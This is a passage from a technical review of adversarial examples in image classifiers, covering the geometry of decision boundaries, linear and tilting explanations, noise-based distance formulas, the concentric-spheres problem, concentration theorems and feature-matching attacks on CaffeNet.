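Squared lengths add up across perpendicular directions, so the 200 directions account for 41 and 36 per cent of an adversarial change's squared length. The difference between two photographs lies mostly outside these directions. So a network can be insensitive to the large changes that turn one photograph into another, but very sensitive to small changes along a limited set of other directions.

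Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, used shared curvature of the decision boundary to explain why a single fixed change, called a universal perturbation, can make a network misclassify most images. They looked for directions along which the boundary curves around many images at once, and proved that small universal perturbations exist whenever there are such directions. To test this, they computed a small subspace of these directions from 100 CIFAR-10 images and drew random changes from it. Each change was a fifth the size of the random noise needed to fool the network on most images, yet the changes fooled it on nearly 85 per cent of unseen images. An earlier method for finding universal perturbations needed at least 2,000 images to do about as well. Retraining a network on such perturbations had not helped much, because the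 subspace contains many other directions that work equally well.

### Fifty perpendicular directions around each image

These measurements describe the boundary near a single closest point or along directions that many images share. Paiton and colleagues measured how close the boundary comes to a single image in many independent directions. For each image, they found the shortest change that altered its label, then repeatedly found the shortest such change perpendicular to all the previous ones, up to 50 in total. They kept every altered image within the valid range of pixel values.

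They applied the method to 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, using standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70. The table shows the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks after changes of a given Euclidean length along the first or tenth direction.

| Length of change | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
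|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

For the standard network, a change of length 0.5 in any of the first ten directions was enough to move every image across a decision boundary. The changes needed in the fiftieth direction were still hard to see.

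A single flat boundary cannot explain the result because the directions are perpendicular. The first direction would point straight at such a boundary, so every direction perpendicular to it would run parallel to the boundary and never cross it. Either the boundary bends around the image, or other parts of it, perhaps bordering other classes, also come close. A boundary can therefore be nearly flat around the point nearest the image and still pass close to the image in many other directions.

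Paiton and colleagues next checked the space between the 50 directions. In each subspace they drew 100 random directions and searched along each one for the boundary. The average distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, mostly over the first few. If the close boundary points belonged to separate small pockets, most random directions would pass between the pockets, and the distances would vary wildly. The ratio of the longest distance in each subspace to the longest distance along its axes was low in most cases, although in some the boundary was much further away between the axes. Fifty flat boundaries at equal distances and right angles to one another would give a ratio of about 7 in the direction midway between all the axes, so a low ratio also suggests that the misclassified regions fill in the corners between the axes.

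This is the most direct evidence against the isolated "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues proposed and compared to the rational numbers, but it has gaps. Paiton and colleagues left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid range of pixel values. For the standard network, this left as little as 40 per cent of the sample in some subspaces, and the omitted directions may well be those with the longest distances to the boundary. They also searched each direction as if it had only one crossing, so they could have missed thin pockets. The measurements show that broad misclassified regions lie close to ordinary images, but they do not rule out small pockets as well.

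The result is also less clear for MNIST, where most pixels are already at or near black or white. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95 per cent of digits, and in subspaces of only six dimensions the boundary was outside the valid range about 90 per cent of the time.

In earlier work, Tramèr and colleagues constructed perpendicular changes to images and then clipped the altered images, resetting any pixel that went beyond black or white. Clipping alters the directions of the changes, and when Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure for 100 MNIST digits, no pair remained exactly perpendicular. The count of about 44 independent directions for one network is therefore less certain, but the evidence that two networks share wrong regions does not require the changes to be exactly perpendicular.

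### Which way the boundary bends

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues trained versions of the ResNet-50 networks with a smooth activation function. At each boundary point they computed the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the perpendicular to the boundary turns as one moves along it. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, and its eigenvectors are the corresponding directions. Restricting the matrix to a subspace let them compare the 50 directions found by the search with random ones. They did this for 50 images and ten adversarial directions per image.

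Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. The boundary curved more strongly between an image and its adversarial examples than between two test images, and more strongly in the subspaces from the search than in random subspaces. In the standard network, the average curvature near ordinary images tended to be negative, so the region of the wrong class bulged towards the image more than it wrapped around it.

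Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had attributed vulnerability to positive curvature, which seems to conflict with this result. But they looked for the few directions in which the boundary is positively curved for many images at once, while Paiton and colleagues averaged over all directions, or over those in which the boundary was closest to a particular image. An average over more than 3,000 directions can easily be negative even when a few shared ones are strongly positive. Fawzi and colleagues, mostly the same researchers who wrote the paper on universal perturbations, also described a bias towards negative curvature in 2017. Positive curvature along shared directions can therefore explain why one change fools a network on many images, but it isn't needed to explain why each image has its own adversarial example.

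The sign of the curvature depends on the order in which the two labels' scores are subtracted, and Fawzi and colleagues report a negative average curvature for ordinary images in their paper's text but a positive one in its results table. Measuring at the nearest boundary point may also favour negative values. If that point is 0.2 away, the boundary can curve away from the image with any radius, but it cannot curve around the image with a radius smaller than 0.2, because another boundary point would then be nearer.

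Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for curvature were wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, the formula used by Poole and colleagues in 2016 had an average error of 0.1. Nine correct curvatures and one extra zero, for the direction perpendicular to the surface, would give this error, and the other spheres fit the same pattern. Fawzi and colleagues counted only the nonzero values, so this mistake would not affect their results. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had an average error of about 150 on the same sphere. As printed, it omits a step that rescales the gradient to length 1. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier calculations may have been correct for the cases they covered. The earlier finding that boundaries are flat in most directions is probably correct, but the exact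 curvature values are less certain.

### Measuring a region across the whole of input space

All of these experiments stay near ordinary images or on paths between chosen ones. Salvatore and colleagues wanted to describe everything that a network accepts as a member of a class. They defined a perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs x to which the network gives class c with a probability above 0.9:

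PM(c) = { x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of pixel values. To sample from this set, they started with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the probability of class c, keeping every pixel in the valid range. They stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9, then began again from new noise, collecting up to a million images.

They summarized the spread of these images with the participation ratio. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the images along the perpendicular axes that best describe their spread (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix), the participation ratio is

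d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

For images with three pixels and variances of 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates. With variances of 1, 0 and 0, it is 1. The ratio estimates how many directions contribute substantially to the spread.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in each class. The gap was even wider for larger images. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The image-and-text model CLIP had a ratio of more than 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and nearly the same for a meaningless prompt of random letters.

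Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, and propose that it causes adversarial examples. They argue that if the region for "cat" fills nearly all the dimensions of input space, every image of something else must lie close to it. They predicted that more robust networks would have regions of lower dimension, and found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones.

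### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise

Each sample starts as independent noise, which already varies in every direction, so noise alone would produce nearly the same participation ratios as those reported. For N images of pure noise with D pixel values, the ratio is approximately D/(1 + D/N), slightly below D because a finite sample is never perfectly even. For a million noise images of CIFAR-10 size, the formula gives about 3,063, compared with the 3,060 measured for the standard network. At ImageNet size it gives about 130,800, and Salvatore and colleagues report "over 130,000".

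We would expect this if the standard network's region lies very close to every starting point. The search would then move each noise image only slightly, so the final images would keep the spread of the originals. Other measurements fit this explanation. The standard networks' samples look like noise and have its flat frequency spectrum, and the distance between the starting and final images approaches zero for regions with the highest dimension. The result for the gibberish prompt fits too, since the starting noise is the same whatever the prompt.

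If the search started from photographs of other classes, the same short moves should leave the participation ratio close to that of photographs, perhaps 10 or 20. The measured dimension would fall by a factor of more than a hundred even though the region was the same, so the figure of 3,060 also depends on where the search starts. Geometrically, any region that contains a small ball around one of its points has all 3,072 dimensions, and this must also be true of the images that people would call cats. The figure of 10 for human concepts comes from measuring a collection of photographs, not from searching for everything people would accept.

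A high participation ratio does not guarantee that a region is close. If a classifier had one flat boundary and pixel values had no limits, the search would move every noise image in the same direction until it reached the boundary. This would remove the variation in that direction and leave the variation in the other 3,071 directions unchanged, so the participation ratio would be 3,071 however far away the boundary was. In Salvatore and colleagues' theoretical model, which treats the region as an ellipsoid, the distance depends on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension.

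As controls, they varied the number of samples, finding that the CIFAR-10 values levelled off by a million, and repeated the main analyses on ImageNet. They also used a second estimate of dimension, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, and it too gave much higher values for the networks than for photographs. But independent noise would also score highly on the second estimate, and none of these controls compares the result with unaltered noise. They started some searches from photographs, but only to measure distance. These distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two were closely related across networks. This supports the claim that standard networks have confident regions for other classes close to ordinary images, which is the part of the argument that matters most for adversarial examples.

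The objection is weaker against the comparison between networks. Every network's samples start from the same kind of noise, so the starting points cannot explain why one network might give 3,060 and another 250. The threshold of 0.9 may explain part of the difference, though. Robust networks typically give a correctly classified test image a probability of only 60 to 70 per cent, while standard networks often give 95 per cent or more. The search must therefore push a robust network well past its usual confidence, and the extra distance could make the final images more alike. Salvatore and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for ImageNet, but this was still above the robust networks' usual confidence. They also sometimes had to change the search method for robust networks by adding noise or momentum.

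The sampling method itself links a high dimension to a short distance, so the two do not independently confirm the theory. A short move preserves the spread of the noise, while a long one can replace it with whatever the network has learned.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training moves the boundary further from the input. In Paiton and colleagues' experiment, the distance increased more along later directions than along the first, and it varied less between directions. The training method affected the boundary much more than the choice of architecture (ResNet-50 or WideResNet-70) did.

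Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, more so near the images than further away. This is separate from any change in distance, because a boundary can become flatter without moving away from the images. The mix of wrong classes close to each image usually became more diverse too, for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 but only six in WideResNet-70.

The changes that fool an adversarially trained network are longer, and people can begin to see them at about the twentieth direction. Some also look meaningful. Paiton and colleagues show ships that the network labels as cars after changes that add something like wheels. Length alone is a poor guide to whether an altered image should keep its label, since one ship could pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, while a horse is still clearly a horse after a change of length 1.2.

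In Salvatore and colleagues' measurements, more robust networks also had samples that spread over fewer dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio, but the decline was far from steady. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21 per cent still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced recognizable animals, and only for some classes. In one network, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognizable and had ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Even then, the main directions of variation in the samples matched those of photographs hardly better than chance. The networks had not been trained to reduce the number of dimensions, so the reduction may be a consequence of greater robustness rather than its cause.

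The highest robust accuracy that Salvatore and colleagues report for an individual network is 71.07 per cent on CIFAR-10, when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The figure comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a fixed set of strong attacks. The best published result is therefore at least that high, but this network still misclassifies about 29 per cent of test images under attack.

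For the networks with the lowest dimensions, the average squared distance from a noise image to a confident region was about 600, slightly more than the 512 expected between two random images. An attack limited to 8/255 per pixel value can cover a squared distance of only about 3. It can therefore take a large change to make a network confident that an image shows a truck, even if its boundary is close enough to many photographs for a small change to cause some error.

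## Theorems and artificial problems with a known boundary

Measurements show that the boundaries of trained networks run close to ordinary images, but not whether a better classifier could keep them further away. Nobody can write down the true boundary between photographs of cats and dogs, so a network's boundary can't be compared with it. Researchers have therefore invented problems in which a formula defines the classes, and proved theorems about how far a typical input can be from an error. This work helps to show whether inputs lie close to errors because of a flaw in neural networks or because of the geometry of spaces with many dimensions.

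### How small changes add up

The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 starts from a linear classifier. This multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and chooses between two labels according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. A change r shifts this score by Σ wᵢrᵢ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the largest shift comes from raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε:

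largest shift = ε Σ|wᵢ| = εmn

Here m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. Suppose m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The shift is 0.03 for a digit with 784 values, but 5.9 for a colour photograph with 150,528. Steps with random signs mostly cancel, and if the weights are all the same size, they typically shift the photograph's score by only about 0.015.

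Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. ReLUs, which engineers choose partly because they are easy to train, are linear wherever they are active. If this is right, one straight step should be enough to make a network misclassify an input. Their fast gradient sign method takes such a step by computing how the loss responds to each pixel and moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, which visibly changes the digits but leaves them readable, the error of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A deep network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of MNIST digits altered in the same way.

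Under the linear account, adversarial examples may transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, and so share its weak directions. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled one of the deep network's adversarial examples, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. The figure was only 54.3 per cent for the deep network and a network that scores inputs by their distance from stored centres.

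*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity by computing the exact linear pieces of a network along a line. An image and its adversarial example lay in different pieces, and the line crossed more pieces in the fast-gradient-sign direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does rule out the literal version, in which both images lie in the same linear piece. But the explanation only requires the score to change at a fairly steady rate between the images, which can happen across many pieces if their slopes are similar.

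### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin objected that the score of an unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the shift to the score stays the same. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Fooling them on 99 per cent of the test digits took changes of Euclidean length 4.6 and 31, or root-mean-square changes per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155. Having 51 times as many pixels therefore made the classifier hardly any more fragile. But the new pixels were interpolated from the old ones, so the test does not cover photographs that gain real detail at a higher resolution.

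They also built a problem with 10,000 dimensions in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted all the pixels on the right about equally. Moving a black-class image by the shortest path to the boundary turns its right half grey, and continuing in the same direction turns it white, so the altered image actually belongs to the other class.

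Tanay and Griffin concluded that a linear classifier is fragile only if its boundary lies close to the data, and they proposed that tilting brings the boundary close. Suppose all the examples of one class lie at (−1, 0) and all those of the other at (1, 0). A vertical boundary through the origin is at distance 1 from both points. If the boundary tilts by 81 degrees, the classifier still labels every example correctly, but the distance falls to cos 81° ≈ 0.16. The shortest path from an example to the boundary then runs almost entirely along the second coordinate, which is the same for every example.

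Real data vary at least a little in most directions, but a boundary's tilt can still be hard to detect if the data vary very little in one of them. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case in which the two coordinates follow bell curves with variances of 1 and 0.000001. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2 per cent of the points, so an accuracy test would barely detect it.

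Overfitting is one possible cause of tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5 per cent of the black-and-white images with pure noise, a classifier that was allowed some training errors stayed within 3 degrees of the best boundary, but one that had to fit every training image tilted by 87 degrees. Barely perceptible changes that looked like noise could fool the tilted classifier. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks are fragile for a similar reason.

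Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate images. A boundary can also tilt because the network relies on a faint but dependable pattern, of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues' retraining experiment revealed. This tilt brings the boundary close to every image but improves accuracy. Tanay and Griffin distinguish it from tilt that does not improve accuracy.

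*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions in which the data vary little. If so, the changes that fool an adversarially trained network should look more like differences between real images. Some of the changes that Paiton and colleagues found do look like this, but there could be other explanations.

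### What errors in noise imply

If a boundary is flat, its distance from an image follows from the share of noisy copies that the network mislabels. Suppose the boundary is at distance t, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. As with the digits of 2013, only the noise's component towards the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is also σ. The error rate μ is therefore Φ(−t/σ), where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a. Solving for t gives

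t = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a length of about σ√n, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a photograph with 150,528 values. The error nearest the photograph is therefore almost 170 times closer to it than a typical noisy copy is.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested this formula in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1 per cent of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted. They concluded that the closeness of adversarial examples is unsurprising, given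 how often these networks fail in noise.

The formula applies to one image at a time. It cannot convert an average error rate over many images into a distance, because a minority of the images may account for most of the errors.

The formula also shows that robustness requires a very low error rate in noise. To move a flat boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 1, a network would have to reduce its error rate in noise of 0.1 from one in a hundred to about one in 10^23, which is too low for any test on random samples to confirm.

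The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of this result to boundaries of any shape. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of an image's noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for the classifier. The theorem limits the distance to an error from the noisy copies, but the original image could be much farther from one. For example, a classifier that is wrong only about images more than 39 away from a photograph could still mislabel about 1 per cent of the photograph's noisy copies. For unaltered images, the argument therefore depends on the evidence that real boundaries are nearly flat. Ford and colleagues found one exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

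### Two spheres, one inside the other

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a problem with a known answer. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates, drawn at random from the surface of one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network's task is to classify which sphere the point came from.

"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from two concentric spheres. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. A search for errors then moved points only along their own sphere, so the correct answer could not change and any error it found was certain to be one. For points on the inner sphere, the nearest error found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The distance of 0.18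 is, however, more than half the gap of 0.3 between the spheres. The search found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

A simpler network shows how such high accuracy can coexist with nearby errors. It has one hidden layer of units that square their inputs, and its rule amounts to rotating the input to new coordinates zᵢ and answering "outer" if

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

The rule is right everywhere on both spheres if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Suppose half of the coefficients are 1.2 and half are 0.4, so that all of them fall outside this range. A typical point on either sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates. The sum is then about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer sphere, and the rule classifies both points correctly. It fails on the inner sphere only where the coordinates with coefficient 1.2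 hold more than three quarters of the squared length. Fewer than one in 10^16 random points on the inner sphere are misclassified, but moving a typical point only 0.26 along the sphere is enough to reach an error.

When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million examples, it learned a rule of this kind. It made no errors on 20 million random points, although most of its 500 coefficients were wrong (325 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure). With 50 million examples, all 500 were right and the network had no adversarial examples. In another run, they started training from perfect coefficients. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps they could find errors again. Training rewards confidence on typical points, and a network can become more confident on them while its worst errors get worse.

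They also proved a limit for any classifier on this problem. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. At 99 per cent accuracy in 500 dimensions, that is 0.10. The average distance is largest when all the errors form a single cap at one end of the sphere. Even then it is small, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, and so does the edge of the cap.

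Across 60 networks of three designs, the measured distances were close to this limit whenever the error rate was high enough to measure. But the limit may not fully explain the distance of 0.18. An error rate of one in 10 million would allow an average distance of 0.23, and the true rate could be much lower.

The theorem allows a classifier to make no errors on the sphere, and therefore to have no nearby ones there. A rule that compares the input's length with 1.15 solves the problem completely. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that should give an almost perfect robust classifier from a modest number of examples. It also notes that copying the label of the nearest training example fails on the outer sphere, because two typical points there are 1.84 apart while a typical point on the inner sphere is only 1.64 away. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised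 Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that an idealised network designed to ignore rotations would also have no adversarial examples on this problem. The failure therefore comes from what ordinary networks learn from finite data, although the number of dimensions determines how close the resulting errors are.

The sphere limit is also a poor guide to MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors along the direction in which digits vary most. It covers 1 per cent of the digits but is 6.59 from a digit on average. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7 per cent, and its errors were only 1.3 from a digit on average. The geometry of the digits would allow a classifier with a similar error rate to be about five times as robust.

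### Limits that hold for every classifier

Other theorems try to cover natural images by making an assumption about where they come from. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator g turns a list z of d independent bell-curve numbers into an image g(z). The generator must be smooth, which in the simplest version means that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor L. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images within a distance η of one with a different label is at least

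1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²)

This holds for any classifier, and the altered image is always one that the generator could have produced. At η = 2L the share is 83 per cent. Suppose we scale the images to have the same average length as the lists z, which is about √d. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, a change of 2 per cent of an image's length is enough for most images. With d = 20, the figure is 45 per cent, so the theorem establishes little about small changes.

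The same assumptions imply that adversarial changes transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and no label comes too close to covering half of them, then the guaranteed share of images for which a single change of length η can alter both answers is only 2δ lower than the share for one classifier. For two classifiers that disagree on 2 per cent of images, a single change of length 2L can therefore alter both answers for at least 79 per cent of images.

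*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that most points in a cube, the shape of the set of valid pixel values, have adversarial examples, provided the data are not too concentrated in a small part of the cube. The guarantee is weaker than the related one for a sphere when distortion is measured as the largest change to any pixel.

There are good reasons to doubt that natural images meet these conditions. Nearly all of the cube looks like television static, so photographs are concentrated in a tiny part of it. They may also have too few dimensions for the generator theorem to matter. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the photographs in one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 dimensions, but that figure measures their spread and need not equal d.

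The generator theorem also counts any change of label, even a correct one, so for a classifier that never makes mistakes, it would show that real images of different classes lie close together. Because the theorem also covers people, Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small changes can fool human vision or smooth generators with many dimensions are the wrong model of natural images. In experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, small changes misled networks most of the time but shifted people's choices only slightly. Human vision therefore appears to be far more robust, which is evidence against the theorem's assumptions.

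A more recent theoretical model, from 2026, concerns the regions that networks learn. Salvatore and colleagues represent the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class as a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random among images with D pixel values. With R as the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii, the expected squared distance from a random image to its surface is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

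The simulation used radii between 6 and 30, chosen to match the estimated volume of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's region. As the dimension d rose to 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. But with radii a tenth as long, it would stay above 400 even at d = 3,072.

### Proofs about networks and their training

A theorem about every classifier cannot explain why networks are more fragile than people, but other proofs concern networks specifically, beginning with those that have random weights. In the linear case, if the weights form a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, that vector is nearly perpendicular to any given image x, and the score of x typically has a magnitude of about ‖x‖/√d. With the threshold at zero, this is also the image's distance from the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, the distance is about 1/55 of ‖x‖.

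*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proved that the same scale applies to random ReLU networks whose layers become narrower. For most such networks and most inputs, a change proportional to ‖x‖/√d is enough, and gradient descent can find it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) covered two-layer networks with many more units than inputs. The fact that one step is enough fits Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks are nearly linear at short range. However, both proofs describe networks before training, when their labels are meaningless, and do not show that the vulnerability must remain after training.

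In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on examples that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They proved that gradient-based training leads to a fragile network even though a robust one would fit the same examples. The cause is the known tendency of such training to find solutions that separate the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of the weights.

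A linear classifier trained on 200 mutually perpendicular examples, each of length √d and labelled +1 or −1, shows how this preference can lead to fragility. The weights of the widest-margin classifier are the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. Its boundary is √(d/200) from every example. The examples are √(2d) apart, so a classifier that copied the label of the nearest example could tolerate changes of up to √(d/2), ten times as large. The linear classifier is fragile because a small step along its weights moves the input slightly towards all the examples of the other class at once, and the 200 small contributions add up.

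Natural photographs are far from perpendicular to one another, so the theorem does not cover them directly. But it is consistent with the sphere experiment, in which training moved a perfect classifier away from its solution. In both cases, the family of networks contains a robust classifier, but training leads to a different one.

### Do adversarial examples leave the surface of real images?

Natural images occupy a thin, curved part of input space, which researchers call the image manifold. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training first brings the decision boundary close to the whole manifold. Training then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that cats and dogs fall just on opposite sides of it. In this model, the shortest path across the boundary runs perpendicular to the manifold, through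 a dimple, and the altered image no longer resembles any natural image in its fine detail. In their experiments, adversarial changes were roughly perpendicular to an estimated manifold.

On the two spheres, by contrast, the errors lay on the data manifold itself. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found errors both on and off the manifold. Ordinary adversarial examples left it, but a search confined to it also found adversarial examples. They argued that errors on the manifold are simply failures to generalise, which become rarer with more training data, whereas errors off it persist.

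Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared ordinary test errors with adversarial examples on an artificial visual problem with a known, highly curved boundary, using enough training data to approximate an unlimited amount. The test errors lay close to the true boundary, in cases that people also find difficult. Adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Confining the search to the manifold removed 90 per cent of the adversarial errors, and most of the rest were close to the true boundary. Training with Gaussian noise, which in effect thickens the manifold, had a similar result.

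The two spheres and images differ in how many dimensions the data fills, which can explain the disagreement. Each sphere's surface has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so almost every direction runs along it. If photographs vary in only a few dozen of 150,528 dimensions, an attacker can move away from them in almost any direction, and the training data covers very few of those directions.

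### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these accounts are compatible. The linear account explains how small changes can move an image across a boundary, and tilting explains how the boundary came to be so close to the data. The noise formula relates that distance to errors we can count, and the random-weight proofs show that networks have boundaries at a similar scale of distance before training. These results are all consistent with boundaries that are nearly flat in most directions. Dimples can be seen as a curved version of tilting, because in both accounts the boundary runs close to the data in directions where the data hardly vary.

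Other pairs of explanations make opposite predictions. If the original dimension argument were sufficient, enlarging images should make a classifier more fragile, but Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging images of digits did not. The concentration theorems imply that no classifier can be robust on data that meet their assumptions, whereas Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir start from data on which a robust network exists. Natural images seem closer to the second kind of data, at least for changes too small to see, because such changes don't affect how people classify them.

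The dimpled-manifold account also conflicts with the idea that networks rely on useful but fragile features. If the changes only push images off the manifold, they should contain no information about the class, yet a new network learned from them in the retraining experiment. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel argue that dimples can explain this result too, but the version of the experiment with consistently misleading labels could succeed only if the changes contained information about real images. Some of the directions that cross a nearby boundary must therefore also be directions in which real cats and dogs differ, even if only slightly.

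## Perturbing an image and watching the explanation change

A unit's label is based on photographs, so it may not hold for other inputs. Researchers can test this with adversarial examples, by changing a photograph slightly and checking whether an account of the network's internal activity still fits.

Szegedy and colleagues thought inspecting single units had so far done little beyond "confirming certain intuitions". They had more hope for methods that examine the whole network, for example to find which parts of an image led to its label. Later experiments challenged both kinds of explanation.

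### Giving one photograph the activations of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered a photograph's activations without aiming at any label. They paired a source photograph, such as a car, with an unrelated guide photograph g, such as a dog. They then searched for an image a that minimised

‖φ(a) − φ(g)‖₂²

while no pixel value differed from the source by more than 10 of 255 steps. In most of their experiments φ(x) was FC7, the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, which has 4,096 units.

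On average, the search removed 88 per cent of the distance between the source's activations and the guide's. The network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 of 100 random pairs, and never gave it the source's label. In 71 of 100 pairs, the three images with the most similar activations were the same for the altered image as for the guide. The altered images contained no visible trace of the guide.

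This result applies to every direction in the layer, not only to single units. For any direction v of length 1,

|⟨φ(a), v⟩ − ⟨φ(g), v⟩| ≤ ‖φ(a) − φ(g)‖₂

Suppose the source and the guide are 100 apart in activation space, and the altered image is 12 from the guide. If a direction gives the source a value of 0 and the guide a value of 60, it must give the altered image at least 48. So a direction labelled "dog" because it separates dogs from cars by a wide margin will also respond to this altered picture of a car. Neither rotating the axes nor searching for more interpretable directions prevents this, because the distances stay the same.

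This works even on a network that has learned nothing. Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on a CaffeNet with random weights. When those weights formed perpendicular patterns, the search again removed 88 per cent of the distance at FC7, and with ordinary random weights it removed 74 per cent. Compression may partly explain this, because a layer that reduces 154,587 pixel values to 4,096 numbers has to give many different images similar activations. It cannot be the full explanation, because the search came closer to its target in one convolutional layer than in a smaller layer below it.

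They also replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and searched again. The resulting images never reduced the distance at FC7 by more than 20 per cent. The network's slopes must therefore change considerably when the pixels of an ordinary photograph change by only a few brightness levels. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that a digit's scores change at an almost constant rate along an adversarial line, but raising one score is much easier than matching 4,096 activations.

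The method worked less well on handwritten digits and other small images, where it often needed changes so large that the guide became visible. It also worked poorly at FC7 in a network that others had retrained to recognise photographic styles. Zhang and colleagues used the same principle in their 2026 attack on vision-language models, so this vulnerability to attack is not limited to the networks of 2016.

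### Unit labels on adversarial images

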